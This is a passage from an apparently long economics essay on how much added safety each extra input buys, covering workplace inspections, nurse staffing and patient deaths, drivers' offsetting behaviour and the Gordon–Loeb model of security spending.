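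Randomly chosen inspections avoid much of this difficulty. Levine and colleagues found that injuries at randomly inspected workplaces in California fell by 9.4 percent relative to similar workplaces without a random inspection (95 percent confidence interval 2.1 to 17.7 percent). The cost of injuries fell by 26 percent (8.3 to 51.3 percent). The larger fall in cost might mean that inspections were especially effective at preventing serious injuries, but the intervals are too wide to be sure. They found no evidence that inspections harmed employment, sales, credit ratings or firms' survival.

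The study is not quite a randomised trial. The researchers did not have the list from which the agency drew its random sample, so they built their own comparison group from firms in the same industry and region. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip firms on their list. For these reasons, the US Department of Labor, in its review of Levine and colleagues, rated the evidence that inspections caused the improvement as "moderate".

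A later study used a federal programme that assigned some inspections by lottery. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, the programme focused on workplaces with two to four times the average American injury rate. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9 percent. This implies that a workplace would have had about 27 serious injuries over those five years without the inspection.

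### Why the estimates differ

The elasticity of −0.04 and the 9 percent reduction measure different effects, so comparing them doesn't show that one policy is feeble and the other useful. Bartel and Thomas estimated what happens across an industry when inspectors visit more of its plants, while the later studies estimated what happens at a plant that gets a visit.

A rough calculation shows that the results are compatible. Bartel and Thomas put the inspection rate in their manufacturing sample at about 30 percent a year, well above the national average. If each visit cuts injuries at the inspected plant by 9 percent for a year and has no effect on other plants, total injuries are 2.7 percent lower than without inspections. Ten percent more visits would lower them by roughly another 0.3 percent, an elasticity of about −0.03. The true effect would be larger if the benefits last longer than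 a year or if the threat of a visit makes other firms more careful.

An effect this small is also easy to miss in industry averages, which vary from year to year for many other reasons. So the early studies that found no significant effect did not show that inspections were useless.

### The same inspections in different places

The marginal product of an inspection depends on where the inspector goes. Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to predict how many injuries an inspection would prevent at each workplace. They estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by inspecting the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many. Either rule could have been worth up to $850 million over the decade they examined. OSHA did not follow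 either rule, so these gains are predictions. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), the same researchers urged the agency to adopt such methods.

Any such rule depends on firms reporting honestly. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* warns that targeting by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that already comply, while missing firms that fail to report their injuries.

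The effect of an inspection also depends on which hazard the inspector finds. Watson (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement*, uses the example of lead and methylene chloride on building sites. Employers can often protect workers from lead by having contaminated clothes washed, but methylene chloride requires expensive air filters and monitoring. A firm may neglect the laundry because its manager does not realise that it would save money. An inspector's order then benefits both the firm and its workers, whereas an order to install the filters is more likely to cost the firm money.

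To look for this pattern, Watson matched plants that OSHA had fined after a surprise inspection with similar plants that it had inspected but not fined. Fines below $100 per worker were associated with a 0.5 percentage point fall in the yearly chance of closure, from a base of about 1 percent. Higher fines were associated with a 0.7 point rise. Neither estimate was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Watson interprets the results as a sign that low fines tend to involve repairs that pay for themselves, but did not measure this directly. A rough estimate of repair costs, based on the wording of the safety standards, even suggested that the violations with lower fines were slightly more expensive to fix.

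Oi's trade-off is clearer in mining. Watson cites a 2022 study by Li, who found that when inspectors forced mines to fix hazards, the lost productivity far outweighed the benefits of fewer injuries, especially for the violations with the highest fines.

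## Nurses and patient deaths: measuring the effect of staffing

Hospitals record every death among their patients, and they differ widely in how many patients each nurse looks after. This makes nursing a convenient case for estimating the marginal product of staff, here the number of deaths one more nurse would prevent. Nurses watch over patients day and night, so there is good reason to expect that an extra nurse would prevent some deaths.

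The best-known estimate comes from a study of 168 Pennsylvania hospitals, *Hospital Nurse Staffing and Patient Mortality, Nurse Burnout, and Job Dissatisfaction* (Aiken, Clarke and colleagues, 2002). Aiken and colleagues asked 10,184 nurses how many patients they had on their last shift, and linked the answers to the records of 232,342 surgical patients. About 2 percent of the patients died within 30 days of admission. For each extra patient in the average nurse's workload, the odds of death were 7 percent higher (95 percent confidence interval 3 to 12 percent). The odds are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving, and when the risk is this small, a 7 percent rise in the odds is almost a 7 percent rise in the risk. Aiken and colleagues calculated that having 6 patients per nurse in every hospital instead of 4 would mean 2.3 more deaths per 1,000 patients, and that going from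 6 to 8 would add another 2.6.

Aiken and colleagues' figures show diminishing returns to each added nurse. A ward with 24 patients needs three nurses on duty at 8 patients each, four at 6 patients each and six at 4. Adding the fourth nurse is associated with 2.6 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, while adding the fifth and sixth is associated with a further reduction of 2.3 in total. Aiken and colleagues found no sign that the effect varied with the level of staffing, but they measured it per patient added to a nurse's load rather than per nurse added to the ward.

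### Sicker patients and richer hospitals

Aiken and colleagues measured an association between staffing and deaths across hospitals at one point in time. Before any adjustment, the odds of death rose by 14 percent for each extra patient per nurse. The figure fell to 9 percent after they adjusted for patients' characteristics, and to 7 percent after they also adjusted for hospitals' size, teaching and technology. These recorded differences accounted for half of the raw association, and unrecorded ones could account for some of the rest. Aiken and colleagues wrote that only data over time could rule out the possibility that poor outcomes led to low staffing.

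Cook, Gaynor and colleagues (2010), in *The Effect of Hospital Nurse Staffing on Patient Health Outcomes*, explain how such a comparison can go wrong in either direction. In simplified form, suppose that the true relation is

death rate = a + b × (patients per nurse) + c × S + error

where S is something that the researcher cannot observe. A comparison that leaves S out does not estimate b. It estimates b + c × d, where d is the average difference in S between hospitals that differ by one patient per nurse.

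If S is the quality of equipment and management, c is negative because higher quality lowers the death rate. Hospitals that can afford many nurses can probably afford good equipment too, so S is lower where each nurse has more patients, and d is also negative. The product c × d is then positive, and the estimated benefit of nurses includes benefits that came from the equipment. If S is instead how ill the patients are, c is positive because illness raises the death rate, but d is still negative because hospitals put more nurses where patients are sickest. The product is then negative, and nurses look less useful than they are. An intensive care unit, for example, has many nurses per patient and many deaths, just as the quarry had many safety officers and many injuries.

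The estimates vary a great deal. In English hospital data, *A multivariable analysis to predict variations in hospital mortality using systems-based factors* linked more nurses per bed to fewer deaths before adjusting for other factors, but to more deaths after. This is probably because hospitals with many nurses also have many doctors, so the analysis could not separate their effects.

*Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes* covers 183,085 patients in eight public hospitals in Catalonia. Patients who received more than 90 percent of the nursing hours they needed had a 59 percent lower risk of death than the rest. But the hours needed depend on how ill the patients are, so with the same staff, a ward with sicker patients is more likely to count as understaffed. Deaths caused by differences in illness that the comparison misses will then look like an effect of understaffing.

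Some recent studies compare days or shifts instead of whole hospitals. Griffiths, Saville and colleagues (2024), in *Nursing Team Composition and Mortality Following Acute Hospital Admission*, followed 626,313 admissions at four centres and found a higher risk of death among patients who had experienced days of low staffing. Morioka, Moriwaki and colleagues (2026), in *Hospital Nurse Understaffing and Patient Mortality, Readmission, and Length of Stay*, compared staffing on 82 Japanese wards with each ward's typical level, across 77,289 admissions. Understaffing during the day shift was associated with more deaths, but understaffing in the evening and at night was not. This method removes the effect of lasting differences between hospitals, though something else may also have gone wrong on the days when nurses were short.

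### Natural experiments

Random assignment would settle the question, as it largely did for workplace inspections, but Cook and colleagues note that it is not available for nurse staffing. Researchers have instead looked for natural experiments, events that change the number of nurses for reasons unrelated to how ill the patients are. Because the patients' illness did not cause these changes, reverse causation cannot explain a link between staffing and deaths.

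In 1999 California passed a law to limit the number of patients per nurse, and the limits took effect in January 2004. Cook and colleagues give the limit on general medical and surgical wards as five patients per nurse. Some hospitals already met it and others were far from it, so the law forced much larger changes on some than on others. Cook and colleagues compared 294 hospitals before and after. Their main outcome was failure to rescue, the share of patients with a serious complication, such as pneumonia or sepsis, who die of it when good care might have saved them.

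| Patients per nurse before the law | Hospitals | Average patients per nurse, 2000–02 | Average patients per nurse, 2005–06 | Failure to rescue, 2000–02 | Failure to rescue, 2005–06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 6 | 53 | 7.06 | 4.71 | 17.7% | 15.5% |
| 5 to 6 | 94 | 5.43 | 4.27 | 17.1% | 13.9% |
| 4 to 5 | 96 | 4.57 | 3.90 | 16.8% | 12.9% |
| 4 or fewer | 51 | 3.44 | 3.45 | 16.0% | 12.7% |

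The hospitals in the top row cut each nurse's load by more than two patients, and their failure-to-rescue rate fell by 2.2 percentage points. At the hospitals in the bottom row, staffing did not change and the rate fell by 3.3 points.

Cook and colleagues then made an instrumental-variable estimate. They predicted each hospital's change in staffing from the gap between its staffing in 2000 and the legal requirement, then related the change in failure to rescue to that predicted change. This excludes staffing changes that hospitals made for their own reasons, such as an influx of sicker patients. The method assumes that, without the law, hospitals with a large gap would have followed the same trend as the rest. That is open to doubt because hospitals with a large gap tended to be smaller. The estimated effect of one more patient per nurse was −0.06 percentage points, in effect zero, with a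 standard error of 0.52 points.

Cook and colleagues' result counts against a large effect but is compatible with a modest one, because its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −1.1 to +1.0 points. Aiken and colleagues had found 7 percent higher odds of failure to rescue per extra patient. At California's rate of 17 percent, that would be about one point, which is at the edge of the interval. When Cook and colleagues compared Californian hospitals before the law, they found a difference of 0.3 points, which is well inside it.

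Patients may also have seen fewer additional nurses than the table suggests. According to *The Labor Market Effects of California's Minimum Nurse Staffing Law* (2013), the hospitals' financial reports show a substantial improvement in the ratios, but two national surveys show no increase in the number of registered nurses in Californian hospitals or in the hours they worked. If the surveys are right, hospitals may have moved nurses from other wards or recorded their hours differently. The law may also have contributed to hospital closures, which ward death rates would not reflect. *California's Minimum Nurse-Staffing Law and its Impact on Hospital Closure, Service Mix* reports that, after the law passed, the hazard rate of closure for Californian hospitals was 2.25 times that of matched hospitals.

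In *Do Strikes Kill?*, Gruber and Kleiner (2010) examined the effect of losing nurses by studying 50 nurses' strikes in New York State between 1983 and 2004, half of which lasted 19 days or more. They compared patients admitted during a strike with patients admitted to the same hospital at other times and with patients at other hospitals in the region. Normally, 1.86 percent of patients died in hospital within ten days of admission. The rate was 0.36 percentage points (19.4 percent) higher for the 38,228 patients admitted during a strike, which amounts to 138 extra deaths. The published version (Gruber and Kleiner 2012) puts the increase at 18.3 percent.

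Although admissions fell during strikes, the patients who still came do not seem to have been sicker than usual. Emergency and non-emergency admissions both fell by about 28 percent, and Gruber and Kleiner found no significant change in patients' age, illnesses or estimated income. Death rates had not been rising before the strikes. The increase during strikes was clearest among patients whose conditions require a lot of nursing, as one would expect if the missing nurses were the cause. Gruber and Kleiner had no count of the nurses still at work, so they could not calculate the number of deaths per nurse lost.

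In 1994 the Danish government began to fund up to a year of leave for parents for each child aged eight or under. More than 97 percent of Danish nurses were women, and many of them took the leave. Employers could not replace them, because nurses needed a licence and national agreements fixed their pay. In *The Returns to Nursing*, Friedrich and Hackmann (2017) estimate that the number of working nurses fell by 12 percent and stayed down. Some counties lost more nurses than others because more of their nurses had young children, and Friedrich and Hackmann compared what happened to patients in each county.

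In hospitals, more patients had to return within 30 days of going home, but there was no sign of more deaths. In nursing homes, deaths among people aged 85 and over rose by 13 percent in the first three years. The reform removed 1,200 nurses and led to 1,700 more deaths a year. The published version, Friedrich and Hackmann (2021), puts the fall in nurses at 15 percent in hospitals and 10 percent in nursing homes, and also finds higher mortality in nursing homes but no sign of it in hospitals.

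Nurses outnumbered doctors by 3.3 to 1 in hospitals and by 300 to 1 in nursing homes, where nurses are usually responsible for noticing that a resident is getting worse and needs to go to hospital. After the reform, the sickest residents went to hospital less often, and more of them died of heart and lung conditions that a hospital could have treated. Hospitals could also cope by coordinating their nurses' leave and sending non-urgent patients elsewhere. Moving some nurses from hospitals to nursing homes might therefore have prevented deaths without new hiring, but with more readmissions.

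### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. If Friedrich and Hackmann had looked only at hospital deaths, they would have found that losing 12 percent of a country's nurses caused no deaths. Proxy measures can be even more misleading. Cook and colleagues also measured bedsores, which nurses can prevent by turning patients who cannot move. At the best-staffed hospitals, the recorded rate rose from 2.2 percent in 2000 to 3.2 percent in 2006, even though failure to rescue was falling. A plausible reason is that attentive nurses were recording more of the sores that patients already had on arrival, and some of these were then counted as having developed in the hospital. Taken literally, the figures for 2005–06 would mean that having more nurses causes more bedsores, and Cook and colleagues dropped the measure.

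The speed of the change also matters. Californian hospitals had more than four years to comply after the law passed, while unions in New York had to give ten days' notice of a strike. Hospitals hired replacement nurses in at least 13 of the strikes, and in those cases admissions did not fall noticeably. The death rate still rose by 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.35 in the other strikes. Much of the harm may therefore have come from losing nurses who knew the hospital and its routines, regardless of how many were on duty. Similarly, Griffiths and colleagues found that filling gaps on ordinary wards with temporary staff reduced the extra risk of death but did not eliminate it. A count of nurses does not distinguish regular staff from temporary ones, just as Oi's headcounts did not capture the effect of inexperienced workers.

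Staff with less training do not make up for missing nurses. Danish employers replaced every nursing assistant who went on leave, but they did not hire extra assistants to cover for nurses on leave. In California, registered nurses continued to work about 86 percent of all licensed nurses' hours, so hospitals did not meet the legal minimum by switching to cheaper licensed staff. Unions had feared that hospitals would dismiss support workers and give their tasks to nurses, but Cook and colleagues had no data to check this. Friedrich and Hackmann add that estimates based on a legal minimum may understate nurses' effect, because the minimum also changes which nurses hospitals employ, whereas the Danish reform selected nurses for leave by the age of their children, not by ability.

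Cook and colleagues offer another explanation for their result, which is that nurses may save lives mainly in combination with other things good hospitals do. If so, the best hospitals would have more nurses and fewer deaths, as in Pennsylvania, but a law that only added nurses would achieve little.

Hospitals start from very different staffing levels. A review titled *Technological innovation for workload allocation in nursing care management* describes a study of 40 hospitals in Chile, where nurses in public hospitals had between 9 and 24 patients each. Each extra patient per nurse was associated with a 4 percent higher risk of death, compared with 7 percent in Pennsylvania. But a nurse who goes from 18 patients to 17 has only 6 percent more time for each, while one who goes from 5 to 4 has 25 percent more. The elasticity of deaths with respect to nursing time per patient is therefore about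 −0.65 in Chile and −0.26 in Pennsylvania. Both figures rest on associations, but diminishing returns would predict a larger effect in Chile, where nurses have less time per patient.

### The cost of preventing a death

Because the Danish study counts both nurses and deaths, it can supply a cost per death averted. The marginal product is

1,700 deaths ÷ 1,200 nurses ≈ 1.42 deaths per nurse per year

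The 1,200 appear to be nursing-home nurses only. Friedrich and Hackmann report 39,000 nursing-home beds and 0.32 nurses per resident, which implies about 12,500 nurses. Their published version gives a 10 percent fall, or about 1,250 nurses, which is close to 1,200.

The other thing needed is the price of a nurse. Suppose that employing one costs $80,000 a year, including pension contributions and cover for holidays. This is an assumption and not a Danish pay figure. Then

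$80,000 ÷ 1.42 ≈ $56,000 per death averted

If a nurse costs $120,000, the result is about $85,000. If the nurse's cost stays at the original figure but the reform caused only half as many deaths as estimated, the result is $113,000.

Averting a death at age 87 usually means postponing it. If each resident lived one more year, the cost would be $56,000 per year of life, but if each lived only three more months, it would be about $225,000. It would be misleading to compare the $56,000 directly with the Department of Transportation's figure of $14.2 million, because that figure is based on the choices of people who mostly have decades left to live.

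An employer also cannot always hire another nurse by paying one more salary. Danish hospitals and nursing homes could not freely raise wages, and Medical Xpress' *Generous parental leave leads to staff shortages, nursing home deaths* (2021) quotes a warning that licensing and wage rules can make shortages hard to fix in the short term. A government that wanted to replace the 1,200 nurses might have had to train new ones first.

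The other two experiments do not yield a usable figure. For New York, the number of nurses lost is missing. For California, the confidence interval for the effect includes zero, so the cost divided by the effect has no upper limit.

Even the Danish figure applies only to nursing homes that had recently lost about a tenth of their nurses. If 1,700 deaths were a 13 percent increase, about 13,000 people aged 85 and over died in these homes in a normal year. If every additional nurse prevented 1.42 deaths, about 9,200 more nurses would prevent all of them, which is impossible, so the marginal product must fall well before that point. The estimate also comes from a loss of nurses, so it is a better guide to the value of replacing them than to the value of raising staffing above its old level.

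If we treat the association as causal for the sake of argument, the Pennsylvania figures show roughly how fast the cost can change. This example assumes that each patient stays five days and that an hour of nursing costs $50. A thousand patients then spend 120,000 hours in hospital, which requires 15,000 hours of nursing at 8 patients per nurse, 20,000 at 6 and 30,000 at 4.

| Change in patients per nurse | Extra nursing hours per 1,000 patients | Extra cost | Deaths averted | Cost per death averted |
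|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 8 to 6 | 5,000 | $250,000 | 2.6 | $96,000 |
| From 6 to 4 | 10,000 | $500,000 | 2.3 | $217,000 |

Preventing a death costs more than twice as much in the second step as in the first. The cost per death prevented might be lower still for the first extra nurses at a hospital with 10 patients per nurse, which hospital groups in California had proposed as the legal limit. Aiken and colleagues could not estimate how many deaths that limit would cause, because too few hospitals in Pennsylvania had that many patients per nurse.

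## Car drivers: when people respond to safer equipment

A driver may respond to a safer car by driving faster or paying less attention, unlike a surgical patient, who does not take more risks when the ward hires another nurse. If drivers respond this way, the car prevents fewer deaths than its engineers predicted. Economists call this offsetting behaviour. Lester Lave and Warren Weber suggested the idea in 1970, and Sam Peltzman of the University of Chicago developed it in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975).

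Peltzman studied safety devices that the US government had made compulsory in new cars in the 1960s. They included seat belts, a padded instrument panel, a dual braking system and an energy-absorbing steering column, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20 percent higher without the devices, assuming that people drove the new cars as they had driven the old ones. Peltzman saw drivers as choosing between safety and "driving intensity", his term for speed, thrills and anything else they can get only by accepting more danger.

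### The engineering effect and the response

Let E be a car's safety equipment and d the intensity with which people drive it. Intensity may depend on equipment, so the realised risk is r(E, d(E)). A small improvement in equipment changes it by

dr/dE = ∂r/∂E + (∂r/∂d) × d′(E)

The first term is the engineering effect, the change in risk if people keep driving as before, and it is negative if the device works. The second term is the effect of changed driving. It equals the added risk per unit of driving intensity times the change in intensity that the equipment causes, and it is positive if people drive safer cars harder. A factory's risk function would have the same term if workers took less care behind a new machine guard.

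In a hypothetical country, 1,000 car occupants and 200 pedestrians die on the roads each year. Deaths in both groups rise in proportion to driving intensity. At any given intensity, new equipment cuts an occupant's risk by 20 percent and leaves a pedestrian's risk unchanged.

| Equipment and driving | Occupant deaths | Pedestrian deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old equipment | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
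| New equipment, same driving | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| New equipment, 10% more intense driving | 880 | 220 | 1,100 |
| New equipment, 20% more intense driving | 960 | 240 | 1,200 |

The engineering effect is 200 fewer deaths. If people drive 10 percent more intensely, the change in driving adds back 100 deaths, a partial offset that leaves half the benefit. At 20 percent the offset is full, and total deaths are the same as with the old equipment. But 40 fewer occupants and 40 more pedestrians die, so a researcher who counted only occupants would think the equipment had saved lives.

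Economic theory does not determine how much drivers will respond. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Automobile Safety Regulation* gives an example in which driving intensity equals S × risk, where S stands for the car's safety features, and the driver's satisfaction is (1 − risk) × intensity. With S = 1, the driver does best at a risk of 50 percent, a deliberately unrealistic figure. If S doubles, an engineer who assumes that intensity stays constant predicts that risk will fall to 25 percent, but the driver doubles the intensity and the risk remains 50 percent.

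This full offset comes from the formula for satisfaction. Substituting for intensity gives S × risk × (1 − risk), which is greatest at a risk of one half whatever the value of S. Other preferences give other results. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, show that a driver with a new airbag might take the whole benefit as safety, take it all as speed, or end up less safe than before.

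### Peltzman's estimate and its critics

In a later interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman said he had a research assistant estimate what the death rate would have been without the devices and compare it with the actual rate. The assistant found no benefit, and Peltzman concluded that the offsets were "virtually complete". His time-series data implied that the rules had saved some occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents, much as in the last row of the table. His cross-sectional data did not show this pattern.

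Peltzman said the result he could put forward "most confidently" was that regulation had not affected the highway death rate, in a passage quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023). He was less certain about the reason, writing in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) that the evidence was "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

Changed driving was only one of the offsets he had in mind. Another was that people would buy some safety equipment without being required to. If half of all buyers would have chosen seat belts anyway, a rule requiring belts changes the equipment of only the other half, so it will save about half as many lives as the engineers expect, even if nobody drives differently.

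Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman's death rates were too aggregated and that some of his proxy measures were unsuitable. Because the rates combined different road users, a boom in motorcycling, for example, would add deaths outside cars even if car drivers had not changed. When Robertson adjusted the model for the involvement of cars and motorcycles and removed the proxies, the results indicated that regulation had reduced deaths. He found no effect on pedestrians.

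Robertson's later study, *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (1981), used records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978. After adjusting for vehicle type and age, he estimated that the federal standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths over the four years. Cars that met the standards also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, the opposite of what Peltzman's account would suggest. Drivers may still have taken modestly more risks, because better brakes also protect pedestrians and could hide the effect.

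The economist Christopher Garbacz also re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and reported little or no sign of an offset in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (1985). Peltzman now calls his own paper "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He adds that his critics dispute the size of the response in particular cases, not the theory. That is true of many economists but hardly of Robertson, who saw no evidence of riskier driving.

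### Seat-belt laws

American states began requiring seat belt use in December 1984, and by 1997 all except New Hampshire did. The staggered dates gave researchers a better test than a single national change would have. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) uses data from the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. It examines car occupants separately from pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom seat belts can affect only by changing how other people drive.

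Reverse causation was a problem here as well, since people are more likely to buckle up where the roads are dangerous. When Cohen and Einav compared different states, one percent more belt use went with 0.11 percent more occupant deaths. Within each state over time, more belt use went with fewer deaths. They then used the seat belt laws as an instrument, as Cook and colleagues had done with nurse staffing laws, and found that one percent more belt use reduced occupant deaths by 0.13 percent. This figure is net of any harm to occupants from faster driving.

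The corresponding estimate for people outside cars was a 0.04 percent fall in deaths, with a standard error of 0.12. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.28 percent to a rise of about 0.20 percent, so some offset is possible. But about 35,000 occupants and 5,000 other people died each year, so one percent more belt use would save about 45 occupants, while even the top of the interval implies only 10 more deaths outside cars. These results do not fit an offset large enough to cancel the benefit.

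The actual benefit was still well below the engineering estimate. Laboratory evidence suggested that belts prevent 40 to 50 percent of deaths among front-seat passengers in accidents. If the figure is 45 percent and nothing else changes, raising belt use from 68 to 90 percent should cut occupant deaths by about 14 percent, or some 5,000 a year. The federal government forecast that this increase would save 5,536 lives a year, while Cohen and Einav forecast 1,500 to 3,000.

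Cohen and Einav trace this gap to the government's figures for belt use rather than to careless driving. Those figures came from drivers in fatal crashes and differed from what observers counted at the roadside. An engineering estimate can be too high for reasons unrelated to how people respond to the equipment.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis of the laws and extended it to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver for not wearing a belt reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9 percent. Weaker laws, which let police fine only drivers stopped for something else, had smaller and less certain effects. In the main models, neither kind of law affected deaths outside cars, but a few alternative versions showed an increase. For instance, when Anderson and colleagues gave more weight to populous states, switching from the weaker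 to the stronger kind of law was associated with more deaths outside cars in three of four models. Some drivers may have responded, but the evidence depends heavily on the choice of model.

### Airbags and antilock brakes

Because state averages don't show which drivers have the safer cars, Winston and colleagues collected data on 1,307 drivers in Washington State between 1992 and 1996, when airbags were still optional. During those years, 271 switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with antilock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking and the car from skidding.

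The model is a linear version of the equation above. An airbag changes the risk of injury by β₁ if speed stays the same, and it changes speed by β₃. Each unit of speed changes the risk by β₂. The net effect is

γ = β₁ + β₂β₃

Winston and colleagues had no record of how fast people drove, so they could estimate only γ. To account for drivers choosing their own cars, they predicted who would have an airbag partly from insurance discounts and from whether the driver had owned another car with one. Neither airbags nor antilock brakes had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. The researchers took this as a sign that drivers had traded the extra safety for quicker trips.

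The numbers do not support so firm a conclusion. Airbags reduced the chance of an evident injury or worse by an estimated 20 percent, with a standard error of 25 percent, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 69 percent fall to a 29 percent rise. The sample contained only 16 accidents that serious. Winston and colleagues give the engineering prediction for injuries as 20 percent in one place and as much as 40 percent in another. The estimate implies no offset if the first figure is right and an offset of about half if the second is. They acknowledge in a footnote that they could not rule out a partial or even a complete offset, but their data could not rule out zero offset either.

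Their evidence on who bought the equipment is more informative. Buyers tended to be safety-conscious, so a plain comparison of cars with and without airbags would overstate the airbag's benefit by including the effect of its owner's caution. The bias can also run the other way, if risky drivers choose the safer cars. Harless and Hoffer, in *Testing Offsetting Behavior and Adverse Recruitment Among Drivers*, considered whether this could explain earlier reports that injury claims had risen after cars got airbags.

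Antilock brakes provide some more direct evidence of changed driving. Evans notes in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* that antilock brakes clearly improve braking on a test track, but that their effect on crashes in traffic is less clear. Winston and colleagues cite a report that taxi drivers with antilock brakes left shorter gaps behind the car in front. A shorter gap offsets some of the stopping distance that the brakes save.

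### Whether people hold risk constant

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a much stronger claim than Peltzman's. In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), he argued that a population's accident rate ultimately depends only on its target level of risk. In symbols, people adjust d so that

r(E, d(E)) = r*

for every level of E, where r* is the target. The marginal product of any safety equipment is then zero in the long run, and only a change in r* can make the roads safer. Peltzman's theory allows an offset of any size, and his full offset was a finding about one set of rules. For Wilde, a full offset is the general case.

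In *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, a debate with Robertson and Pless, Wilde cites evidence from countries that switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Accidents fell after the switch, then returned to their old level as drivers realised that the danger was smaller than they had feared. This is good evidence that people respond to the danger they perceive, but it reveals little about how they respond to safer equipment, because the switch gave drivers no lasting protection to offset. Hoyes, in *Risk homeostasis theory*, reports that people in a driving simulation overcompensated for a change in risk in some specific behaviours, but the participants were in no physical danger.

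Risk homeostasis does badly on the harder test of the seat-belt laws. Anderson and colleagues found that four or more years after a state introduced the stronger kind of law, its occupant death rate was still about 8 percent lower. They found no such reduction in deaths outside cars. This weakens a reply that Wilde's supporters could make, that people's target level of risk had fallen, because people who wanted less risk would presumably have driven more carefully, which should have reduced those deaths too. Adams, in *Risk homeostasis and the purpose of safety regulation*, considers the theory plausible but untestable, because nobody can measure the target. O'Neill and Williams (1998), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, consider it refuted by a large body of evidence. The evidence fits a partial offset that varies from one device to another and is sometimes too small to detect.

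### What an engineering estimate can predict

An engineering estimate predicts the actual effect of safer equipment only if people behave as they did before. A crash test measures how well a seat belt protects its wearer at a set speed, but not how fast the wearer will choose to drive. The same limit applies to laboratory estimates for any other safety input that people can respond to.

Drivers are likely to respond more when they notice the equipment and gain something by relying on it. A driver feels antilock brakes working on a wet road but may never know that the steering column is designed to collapse in a crash. By this reasoning, drivers were unlikely to offset the full benefit of several of the devices Peltzman studied by driving less carefully.

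Winston and colleagues point out that an offset is not necessarily a waste, because drivers who use their safer cars to get home sooner gain something they value. The pedestrians in the last row of the table gain nothing from these faster trips. Drivers also have no wish to defeat their own seat belts, unlike attackers, who adapt to defeat a computer network's defences.

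## Computer security: the shape of returns and the number of defenders

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, developed the best-known economic model of computer security. They modeled how much a firm should spend to protect one set of information, such as a customer list, against attackers who do not react to its defenses. They found that, under certain conditions on the shape of the returns to spending, the firm should never spend more than about 37 percent of the loss it expects. The result is widely cited, often without those conditions.

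### The Gordon and Loeb model

The information has a vulnerability v, the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm adds no further security. L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the probability that an attack comes at all. If a breach would cost $2 million and the chance of an attack is 50 percent, L is $1 million. Without new spending, the firm expects to lose vL. Once it has spent z dollars, an attack succeeds with probability S(z, v), which is a risk function with money as its only input. The firm chooses z to minimise

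z + L × S(z, v)

Gordon and Loeb make three assumptions about S. Perfectly safe information stays safe, spending nothing leaves the vulnerability at v, and each further dollar lowers S by less than the one before, and S approaches zero without reaching it. The model has no fixed costs, so even the first dollar lowers S. They defend this by treating z as spending on top of the security the firm already has.

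Many functions meet these assumptions. Gordon and Loeb worked with two families, which I will call the ratio formula and the power formula:

ratio formula: S = v/(αz + 1)^β

power formula: S = v^(αz + 1)

Here α (above 0) and β (at least 1) measure how productive the spending is.

This example uses the ratio formula with v = 0.5, L = $1 million, α = 0.00001 and β = 1. The next dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by αvL/(αz + 1)² dollars, which is $5 for the first dollar. This saving falls to one dollar when αz + 1 = √5, so the best z is (√5 − 1)/0.00001, or about $124,000. Spending that amount lowers the breach probability from 50 to about 22 percent and the total of spending and expected loss from $500,000 to $347,000.

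The firm in this example spends 24.7 percent of its expected loss. The share cannot exceed (β/(β + 1))^(β + 1), which is 25 percent for β = 1, 30 percent for β = 2, and approaches 1/e, about 37 percent, as β grows. Under the power formula, the share also cannot exceed 1/e.

The formulas disagree about which information to protect, as the same values of L, α and β show:

| Vulnerability | Expected loss without spending | Best spending, ratio formula | Best spending, power formula |
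|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100,000 | $0 | $36,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $124,000 | $179,000 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $200,000 | $0 |

At a vulnerability of 90 percent, the first dollar saves only 95 cents under the power formula, so the firm should spend nothing and accept an expected loss of $900,000. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a firm trying to sell a division, where so many people may know about the sale that watching employees would hardly help to keep it secret. Gordon and Loeb advise managers to concentrate on moderately vulnerable information, but this advice depends on the power formula. Under the ratio formula, the firm should spend the most on its most vulnerable information.

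### Where the 37 percent comes from

Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proved that the bound holds whenever S is log-convex in spending, meaning that each further dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Independent protections behave roughly like this. If one filter stops half of all attacks and another stops half of those that get through, a quarter remain. A sensible firm buys the most cost-effective filters first, so the percentage removed per dollar doesn't rise as it spends more.

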